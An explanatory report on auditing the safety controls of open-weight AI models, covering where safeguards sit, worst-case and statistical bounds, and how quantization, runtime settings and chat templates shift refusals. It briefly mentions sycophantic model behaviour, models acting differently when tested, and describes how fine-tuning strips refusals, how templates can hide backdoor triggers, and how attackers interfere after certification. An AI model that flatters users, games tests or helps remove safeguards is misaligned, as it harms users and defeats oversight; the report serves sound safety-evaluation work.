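# Auditing the safety controls of open-weight AI models: what an audit can and cannot establish

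## What an open-weight release gives away, and what an audit is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can download and run it. Developers usually add safeguards before release, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or keeping hazardous material out of its training data. Anyone with a copy can then change the model, and some changes remove those safeguards. An audit is an independent check of stated safety claims against evidence, ending in a written opinion. Open-weight models make this check harder because the auditor examines one version of the model, while the public may soon be running modified versions.

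### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. Training sets the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model by training it further on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. That low cost lets a small company adapt a general model to legal drafting or to a minority language that the developer neglected, but it also lets someone who wants to misuse the model train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

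Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places releases on a scale. At the closed end, users can reach a model only through an app or an API, which lets other software send the model requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without handing over the weights. An open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, makes the weights available for download. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, and places no restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models fall well short of that, because Meta attaches a restrictive licence and publishes the code for running the models but not for training them.

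An auditor who has the weights can test the model, examine its internals and alter it. But the weights come with no record of what went into training. If a developer claims to have removed dangerous material from the training data, an auditor can check whether the model seems ignorant of the subject, but would need access to the data to confirm that the material was removed.

### Where safeguards sit

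Whether a safeguard survives release depends mostly on where it sits.

| Location | Example | Does it bind someone who holds the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering out hazardous biology texts before training | Partly. Every copy lacks the knowledge, but further training can supply it |
| Trained behaviour | Refusal training | Only until someone changes the weights |
| Filters around the model | A second program that blocks harmful requests or answers | No. The holder can leave the filter out |
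| Control of access | Customer checks, monitoring, account bans | No. The holder needs no account |

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model to withhold it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. When the institute's staff tested the hacking skills of two leading Chinese open-weight models, they met only occasional refusals, which hardly slowed them down.

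With data filtering, the model never learns the material in the first place. In AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an earlier post, the institute's researchers named filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, citing an experiment in which it resisted harmful fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training. (Their other choice was an audit with full access to the model.)

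A filter around the model is a separate program, and someone who runs the model on their own machines can choose not to run the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves output filters off its list of open-weight safeguards for this reason. Developers still have reasons to publish filters alongside a model. AISI points out that filters guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give companies that build products on the model something ready to use. A company that hosts an open-weight model and keeps the filter on constrains its own customers, but not people who download the model and run it themselves.

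For the same reason, an open-weight model's score for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) is much less informative about users with their own copy than about users who reach the model through somebody else's service. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had evaluated. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts.

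### Why control ends at release

The removable filter is one of six reasons Casper and colleagues give for why open-weight models are hard to manage. Another is tampering, which is probably the most important one for an auditor. Fine-tuning aimed at removing safeguards can succeed, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. An auditor who tests a built-in safeguard is therefore estimating how much work it takes to remove it. Some people already do this work. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are in circulation.

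Release is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual users, but motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, whereas a fix to a closed model reaches every user at once.

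The developer of a closed model also sees its traffic and can find out who its customers are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Most use of an open-weight model happens on machines the developer knows nothing about, and researchers struggle even to establish how widely people use a given model and for what. Casper and colleagues add that many parties, often in several countries, tend to modify an open-weight model in turn and pass it on. Any one of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (one that stays hidden until a trigger sets it off), and it may be hard to tell afterwards who is responsible.

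Size does limit who can run the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But size offers less protection than it seems to, because people can rent servers, and that protection weakens over time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year as of August 2025.

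### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

The leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

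These lags depend on the date they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is larger.

The gap on hacking skills looks somewhat wider. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its index of cyber capability. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organizations use different tests, so their numbers do not form a trend. Both results suggest, though, that after a hacking capability appears in a closed model, where the developer can watch for misuse, defenders have roughly half a year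 before it appears in a model that anyone can download.

### What openness gives in return

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money study one and build on it. Bengio and colleagues stress that this matters for poorer regions, which might otherwise have little part in AI development. Users who host a model themselves can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and no provider can alter or retire their copy. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On test tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

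The main benefit for auditing is that outsiders can examine the model without asking permission. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. More scrutiny makes it more likely that somebody finds a given flaw, though Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed. The same access helps attackers, who can look for weaknesses in an open-weight model and then try them on similar closed ones. When a researcher does find a flaw, the copies already in use still contain it.

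### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of what an organisation does, records, builds and claims. The purpose of an audit is assurance, which means that other people should be able to rely on a stated fact or on a finding that the organisation meets some standard, so an audit must start from a claim or a standard. The auditor must also be independent. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal audit department independent enough, and they hold that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result.

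"Evaluation" is a much broader word. It covers any measurement or analysis of a model, or of the organisation behind it, whoever carries it out. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models was a useful independent evaluation, but it measured capability rather than checking a safety claim that Z.ai had made. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both.

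In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one means little without an account of how hard the testers tried, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded. An auditor can use the results as evidence, but red-teaming alone is not an audit.

The developer also publishes its own report, often called a "system card" or "model card". The report's writers know more about the model than any outsider, but they work for the company that wants to release it. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it described how it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account frank and unusual for a product launch, but observed that nobody outside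 the company could check its numbers until the weights were released. An auditor would start from the same claim, decide what evidence could confirm or refute it, gather that evidence independently, and sign an opinion that states its limits.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, and readers tend to assume they guarantee more than they do. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

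| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, mostly from the outside, plus a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals and logs, safety documents, staff across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
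| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques; compromised hardware suppliers |

The levels differ in how far the auditor takes the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor tested the system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor might report having reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat.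 Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Writing in January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Brundage and colleagues designed the scheme for closed models. They write that only a subset of it is relevant to open-weight models, because it exists largely to solve auditors' access problems, which open weights do not always pose, and because safeguards and governance also differ. On capability alone, the leading open-weight models would qualify as frontier. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, and they suggest, as an illustration, that "most advanced"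 could mean companies whose systems came within three months of the best at the time. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was within that three-month limit when its weights were released.

The levels also fit open-weight models awkwardly because they combine kinds of access that an open release separates. Anyone who downloads the weights gets, for that one model, much of the internal access that the scheme otherwise reserves for AAL-3. They do not get training records, minutes of the release decision, interviews with staff or access to the developer's other models. Studying the weights alone can therefore reveal a great deal about the model but less about the organisation than an AAL-1 audit would.

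Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes, since a hosted system's filters, tools and instructions may change within weeks. The files of a released version of an open-weight model do not change, and an auditor can identify them exactly. But other people change their own copies, and they have no duty to tell the auditor.

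## Which safety claims an audit can test

An auditor cannot test the statement "this model is safe" because it doesn't specify which copy of the model is meant, who is running it, or what it is safe compared with. These details vary for an open-weight model. The developer's original version may refuse nearly every harmful request, while a modified copy uploaded a week later refuses none. The auditor therefore has to break the statement into narrower claims, each with its own evidence.

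### The claims inside "this model is safe"

| Claim | Example | Evidence | Does it hold after someone changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The auditor tested these exact files with these settings | File fingerprints, a record of the settings | It stays true of the original files and does not cover the copy |
| Default behaviour | Run as recommended, the model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of a given kind | Tests with prompts | No |
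| Worst-case capability | A team with a stated budget could not get more than a stated level of dangerous performance from the weights | Tests on copies whose safeguards the auditor has removed | Yes, up to the stated budget, so far as the tests found the worst case |
| Durability | Removing the refusals takes at least a stated amount of work | Removal attempts with their costs recorded | It describes the cost of the change, and lapses when someone finds a cheaper method |
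| Marginal risk | The release adds little to what people can already do | The same tests on existing models and tools | Only if the comparison used modified copies |
| Deployment | A named company runs the model with certain filters and monitoring | Inspection of the live system and its logs | Only while that company keeps the set-up the auditor saw |

The other claims depend on the identity claim. An auditor can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that almost certainly changes if even one byte of the file does, so that anyone can later check whether they have the same model. The record also needs the recommended settings, including any standing instructions and tools, because these affect what the model does. A fine-tuned or compressed copy will not match the hash, and the mismatch does not show whether the difference is trivial or serious.

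Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that an evaluation of a released model does not transfer to its derivatives, and that the gap grows with each generation of copies. This is right for default behaviour but too strong for worst-case capability, where the auditor has already tampered with the model and intends the result to cover copies that others make on a similar budget. When the developer releases a new version, however, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change in training, architecture, tools or mode of release.

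An audit can most easily test claims about a model's default behaviour, but default behaviour is a poor guide to worst-case capability. A model's safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gap for two model families, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that it widened as the models grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, treats analysis of malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for assessing the worst case. Developers seldom supply evidence designed for open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and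 early 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

It makes sense to settle worst-case capability before durability. If a model can do nothing dangerous even without its refusals, it hardly matters that they are easy to remove. Otherwise, the case for release has to rest either on how hard they are to remove or on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness. But a claim about marginal risk needs a date, because the available models and tools keep changing.

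### The worst case in symbols

Let B be a budget and M(B) the set of modifications that someone could make to the released model with that budget, including the option of changing nothing. Let R(m) be a measure of the harm the model can do after modification m. It might be a score on a test of hazardous biology, or the number of attacks the model completes on a practice network. The quantity of interest is the worst case:

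W(B) = the maximum of R(m) over all m in M(B)

An auditor can try only a finite set of modifications, T, which is part of M(B). It follows that

the maximum of R(m) over all m in T ≤ W(B)

The worst result in an audit is a lower bound on the true worst case. The true figure may be the same or far higher, and an auditor can't tell which from the bound alone.

An audit cannot try every possible attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. There are also many ways to tamper with a model. As Casper and colleagues note, even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its training examples, length and method, and a safeguard that withstands some attacks may fail against others.

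The choice of T can change the conclusion. In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3 model that they had trained to forget hazardous biology answered 26% of multiple-choice questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The best prompt-based attack raised the score to 28%, so an auditor who tried only prompts would have believed that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

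Tampering tests do not strictly give an upper bound on the worst case, though Tse and colleagues describe them as giving "tighter upper bounds", because a better tampering method may always exist. A fine-tuning test can still give a rough upper limit on what prompts alone could achieve, since Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually outdid prompt attacks.

W(B) cannot fall as B grows, because someone with $10,000 can make every modification that someone with $1,000 can make. If an auditor's worst score drops when the testers spend more, the testers chose less effective attacks or the measurements are noisy. For a fixed B, W(B) also tends to rise over time as computing gets cheaper and people publish new methods, so auditors need to give a date as well as a budget for any worst-case claim.

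Let C be the cost of producing an equally capable model without safeguards, either by training one from scratch or by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. An attacker who can spend C can ignore the protected weights and use the new model instead. The formula counts replacing every weight as a modification, so for budgets of C or more, W(B) is at least as high as the harm the unprotected model could do, however good the developer's safeguards are. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes attackers who can afford to train from scratch or distil the model. C can fall suddenly, for example when another developer releases a comparable model without safeguards.

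Durability is the smallest budget at which W(B) reaches a given harmful level. An audit can overestimate durability, whereas it can underestimate W(B). If testers remove a safeguard for $200, removal costs at most $200. But if they spend $20,000 and fail, removal might still cost much less, using a method they did not try.

Proving that attacks require some minimum effort would take a mathematical argument covering every attack in some class. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, distinguish a certificate that holds for one specified attack from one that holds for a whole family of attacks. The broader certificate must hold even for the fastest attack in the family. Readers may assume a durability figure is of this broader kind if it is reported without a list of the attacks it is based on.

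### What 300 clean prompts show

For default behaviour, an audit can put an upper bound on the failure rate as well as a lower one. Suppose an auditor draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large, defined pool and sends each to the released version, and the model gives no harmful answers. If its true failure rate on that pool were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 4.9% at p = 1% and smaller at any higher rate, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate on the pool is below about 1%. More generally, a test of n randomly drawn prompts with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n.

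Ruling out rarer failures takes much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that showing a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures, below 0.1% about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass the 299-prompt test about three times in four.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158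 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it is large.

Even a perfect sample bounds the failure rate only for the pool of prompts it was drawn from. The failures may all occur on requests that are rare in that pool, such as those in a language the test writers did not use, and real users may send mostly such requests. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless some argument links the test prompts to real ones.

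The average failure rate over a pool of prompts does not describe the results an attacker will get once they find a prompt that works. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 0.5%, which an audit cannot rule out by running 300 test prompts without a harmful answer. Someone with their own copy of the model who tries 300 fresh prompts from the same pool has a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and no provider is watching to cut them off. They can then reuse and adapt any prompt that worked.

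The calculation no longer applies once someone changes the weights. The 300 trials tested only the released version, and a modified copy is a different model with its own failure rate. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would not help, since they too would test only the original.

A deployment claim can fail in a similar way even when the sampling is sound. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker with lasting access to a system, such as control over the data its tools return, who waits until an assessor has certified the system before interfering. During the assessment, the system looks exactly like a clean one, meaning one that nobody is attacking. Suppose that interference raises the failure rate from 1% to 50% and that the assessor certifies 95% of clean systems. Over 1,000 unmonitored tasks, Singh's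 formula gives an average of about 465 extra failures (1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95). A stricter test that still certifies 95% of clean systems does not reduce that number.

In Singh's trials with a simulated banking agent, interference after certification caused about two extra security violations in every four tasks. A deployer can create the same problem by swapping in a modified copy of the model after the audit. The auditor can either limit the safety claim to the inspection period or require continued monitoring.

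### Setting the budget

A worst-case claim means little until the auditor sets B, which should reflect the people who might misuse the model. Tse and colleagues divide these people into four tiers but don't attach sums of money to them, so the tests in the last column below illustrate one way to turn the tiers into budgets.

| Actor | Means | A matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Published jailbreaks and other ready-made bypass tools; they do not modify weights | Known prompt attacks, plus any stripped copies already online |
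| Skilled developers | One server and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models | Short tampering runs costing tens or hundreds of dollars |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fine-tune the whole model, build agents around it and optimise the full system | Weeks of specialist work with purpose-made training data |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | The strongest effort the auditor can mount, with its shortfall stated |

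The low figure for skilled developers has some support. Casper and colleagues observe that a tampering run of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. These sums cover computing but not the skill and time of the people involved. They may also omit the hardest part, which is getting suitable training data, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far this need holds attackers back. An auditor should therefore state computing, staff time, expertise and data separately rather than as one dollar figure.

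Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any one tier, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In the notation above, the modified copy then joins M(B) for everyone who can download and run it, so an ordinary user's worst case rises to whatever the team achieved. Durable safeguards may have taken the team weeks to remove, but they don't slow anyone who downloads the modified copy.

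B is therefore better set by the budget of the best-equipped actor likely to publish a stripped model than by the skill of a typical user. That actor is probably a professional team, since a government programme may well prefer to keep a stripped model to itself. Bengio and colleagues rightly note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but one person with both can share the result with the rest. However, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to remain concentrated among well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and running such models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

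Tse and colleagues want developers to judge dangerous capability by the "upper envelope", meaning what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. This standard is sensible for capability but poor for durability, because an actor with resources comparable to a developer's may be able to train an equivalent model, and safeguards do not constrain someone who can do that. For such actors, it is more useful to ask how much time and money the release would save them, which belongs under marginal risk.

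### The value of a bounded claim

An audit may be useful for testing some safety claims even if it can never establish the worst case. A sceptic may reasonably doubt that it is worth paying for, because release is irreversible and a single successful attacker is enough, so a report that some testers tried some attacks and failed may only give false comfort. Kaur describes critics who have similarly dismissed safety benchmarks as close to worthless, and replies that a test can be informative about some claims and useless for others, and that one can often calculate which.

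If testers with a modest budget get dangerous performance out of a model, that result is a conclusive lower bound. The true worst case is at least that bad, and no later test can overturn the finding. A developer can act on it while the weights are still private. Similarly, if testers can remove a safeguard with few resources, they have disproved the claim that it is durable.

A clean result is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the testers' skill as well as the number of attempts. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that brings out a dangerous ability 90% of the time when a model has it, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the risk is acceptable. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, so it reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. On a test where a dangerous model fails one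 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model fails one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor.

An official can use such a figure to decide whether to release a model. Suppose the official starts at even odds that the model is dangerous and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, the odds of danger must fall to 1 to 100 or lower before release. Two independent clean campaigns would cut them to 1 to 81, which is not quite enough, and a third would cut them to 1 to 729.

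The calculation depends on the 90% figure, which testers have to measure by running the same procedure on a model they know to have the ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the result. The figure will be too high if the model under audit behaves differently when it detects a test, and probably also if its safeguards are unfamiliar. Repeat campaigns count as independent only if each uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the last attempt, so a hundred prompts from one expert who learns from each reply count as one trial.

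Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to how engineers allow for uncertainty by designing buildings to hold several times their intended load. If a safeguard withstands a test with ten times the likely attacker's budget, the auditor still has no proof that it is safe, but the claim can remain true even if the attacker's methods improve somewhat.

The sceptic is right to object to one common practice, citing a high refusal rate as evidence against rare and catastrophic misuse. Kaur calculates that passing 100,000 independent prompts without a failure cannot even double the odds in the model's favour if the harm in question occurs less than about 14 times in a million. An open-weight model's refusal rate also measures a safeguard that the people of most concern will remove. A claim about what the model can do once that safeguard is removed, limited to a stated budget and date, is more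 useful to someone deciding whether to release the weights.

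## Testing the safeguards as released

Many people who download an open-weight model leave its safeguards in place and run it roughly as the developer recommends. They need to know whether it will refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. An auditor can find out with fairly ordinary tests, as long as the report identifies the files and settings tested.

### Fixing the version under test

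A hash identifies a single file, but a released model is a folder containing the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format that covers the whole folder. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list. Anyone can then check that the files came from that publisher and that nobody has altered them since. A valid signature is not evidence that the model is safe, however, and the folder may not contain everything that affects a test.

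| Part of the set-up | How a change can alter results | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Any behaviour may change | Hash of each file, publisher's signature |
| Numerical precision | Refusals can rise or fall, depending on model and method | Format, and the tool and settings that produced it |
| Prompt template | A mismatch with the training format can weaken refusals | Hash of the template |
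| Default system prompt | Small differences in wording can shift answers | Full text |
| Runtime settings | Verdicts on individual prompts flip, and sometimes the overall rate moves | Sampling settings, software versions, hardware |
| Companion filter | A different policy or threshold blocks different texts | The filter's own hashes, policy and threshold |

Numerical precision probably matters most in practice. Developers typically publish weights at full precision, and other people then quantize them, rounding each weight to one of sixteen values (4 bits) so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and various precision levels. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved, so a check of answer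 quality alone would have missed the drop in refusals.

Quantization can also make refusals more common. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, though it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was more likely than its original to continue a harmful answer that had already begun. When Kaya instead gave the models random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, their behaviour barely changed on average. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding, and an auditor cannot predict it from the number of bits. Both authors tested models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the shifts may not be the same size in the largest models.

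An audit of the full-precision files thus leaves the 4-bit copies untested. If the developer publishes its own compressed version, the auditor can test it separately. It is hard even to confirm that other people's copies came from the audited weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly and compare hashes. The obstacle is mostly missing documentation. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

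Runtime settings can affect a model's safeguards as much as its files do. As a model generates text, the software keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, and users can compress that cache to save memory. In tests from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a 3-bit cache cut the refusal rate of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 51.9% to 32.8%, while a Gemma 2 model hardly changed. With a 4-bit cache, the DeepSeek model's overall refusal rate fell by only two percentage points, but it answered 13% of the requests it had previously refused.

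The prompt template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model saw in training. A mismatch with that format can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can change a model's behaviour by editing only the template, and can hide a trigger there. The paper reports 3,130 different templates among the 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in the most common compressed format. An auditor who hashes only the weights would miss any change to the template.

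### How much access the auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what the auditor can see and do. Its categories come from software testing, except for "outside-the-box" access, which the paper introduced.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | Does publishing the weights supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
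| Black-box | Queries and answers | Test sets, hand-written attacks | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks that use those probabilities | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the ability to fine-tune | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's internals, tampering tests | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, records, the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built the model | No |

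*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit requires at least query access, partly because the answers come from the actual system and show how it behaves in practice. But an auditor querying a hosted service cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. With the weights, the auditor can run the model without its filter and measure the model and the filter separately.

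White-box access also helps auditors search for failures. An automated attack can use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would move the model towards a given answer. Casper and colleagues explain that these attacks often produce prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. If the auditor uses only hand-written prompts, the failure rate may be low because the testers did not think of the prompts that would have worked.

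Definitions of "white-box" access differ. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes training data and development documents, whereas Casper and colleagues class those as "outside-the-box" access. An open-weight release gives the public white-box access only in the narrower sense. An audit report that claims "full white-box access" should therefore list what the auditor had access to.

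Information the developer hasn't released affects even simple refusal tests. If a public set of test prompts was in the training data, the model may have learned to refuse those specific prompts, and the auditor may need the data to find out. Knowing which languages and kinds of request the refusal training covered would let the auditor concentrate on the ones it left out. With the developer's internal test results, the auditor could spend less time repeating old tests.

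Data filtering is even harder to check from outside. Casper and colleagues complain in their 2026 paper on open-weight models that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used to do so. Some filtering experiments have greatly reduced a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, while one on gpt-oss was ineffective, and the missing details make it hard to work out why the results differ. To check a filtering claim, an auditor would want the developer's filtering rules, counts of what they removed, and samples of both the rejected and retained documents.

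### Auditing before release

A developer cannot recall published weights, so an auditor who finds a serious problem after publication can do little more than warn people. Before publication, the developer can still retrain the model, delay the release or cancel it. The auditor also has more leverage then, because a developer that wants a favourable opinion has a reason to hand over its records.

According to Hurel and colleagues, evaluators who work before deployment typically test development checkpoints, snapshots saved during training. If training continues afterwards, the auditors will have tested different files from the ones people download. It makes sense to look for problems in a checkpoint while there is time to fix them, then rerun the tests on the final files and record their hashes. On release day, anyone can compare those hashes with the hashes of the released files. Brundage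 and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid, and matching hashes are an obvious condition to include.

Developers of closed models often resist giving auditors deep access because they fear that the auditors will leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest several protections, including work on the developer's premises and remote tools that let auditors run tests without copying the model. A leak would do much less commercial harm to a developer that plans to publish its weights anyway. But that developer still needs these protections until the audit ends, because a leak would release the model before anyone had decided that releasing it was safe.

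### Testing refusals

The basic test is to send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the auditor also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. XSTest, a widely used set, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), starting a model's reply with an apology was enough to make it refuse both safe and unsafe prompts.

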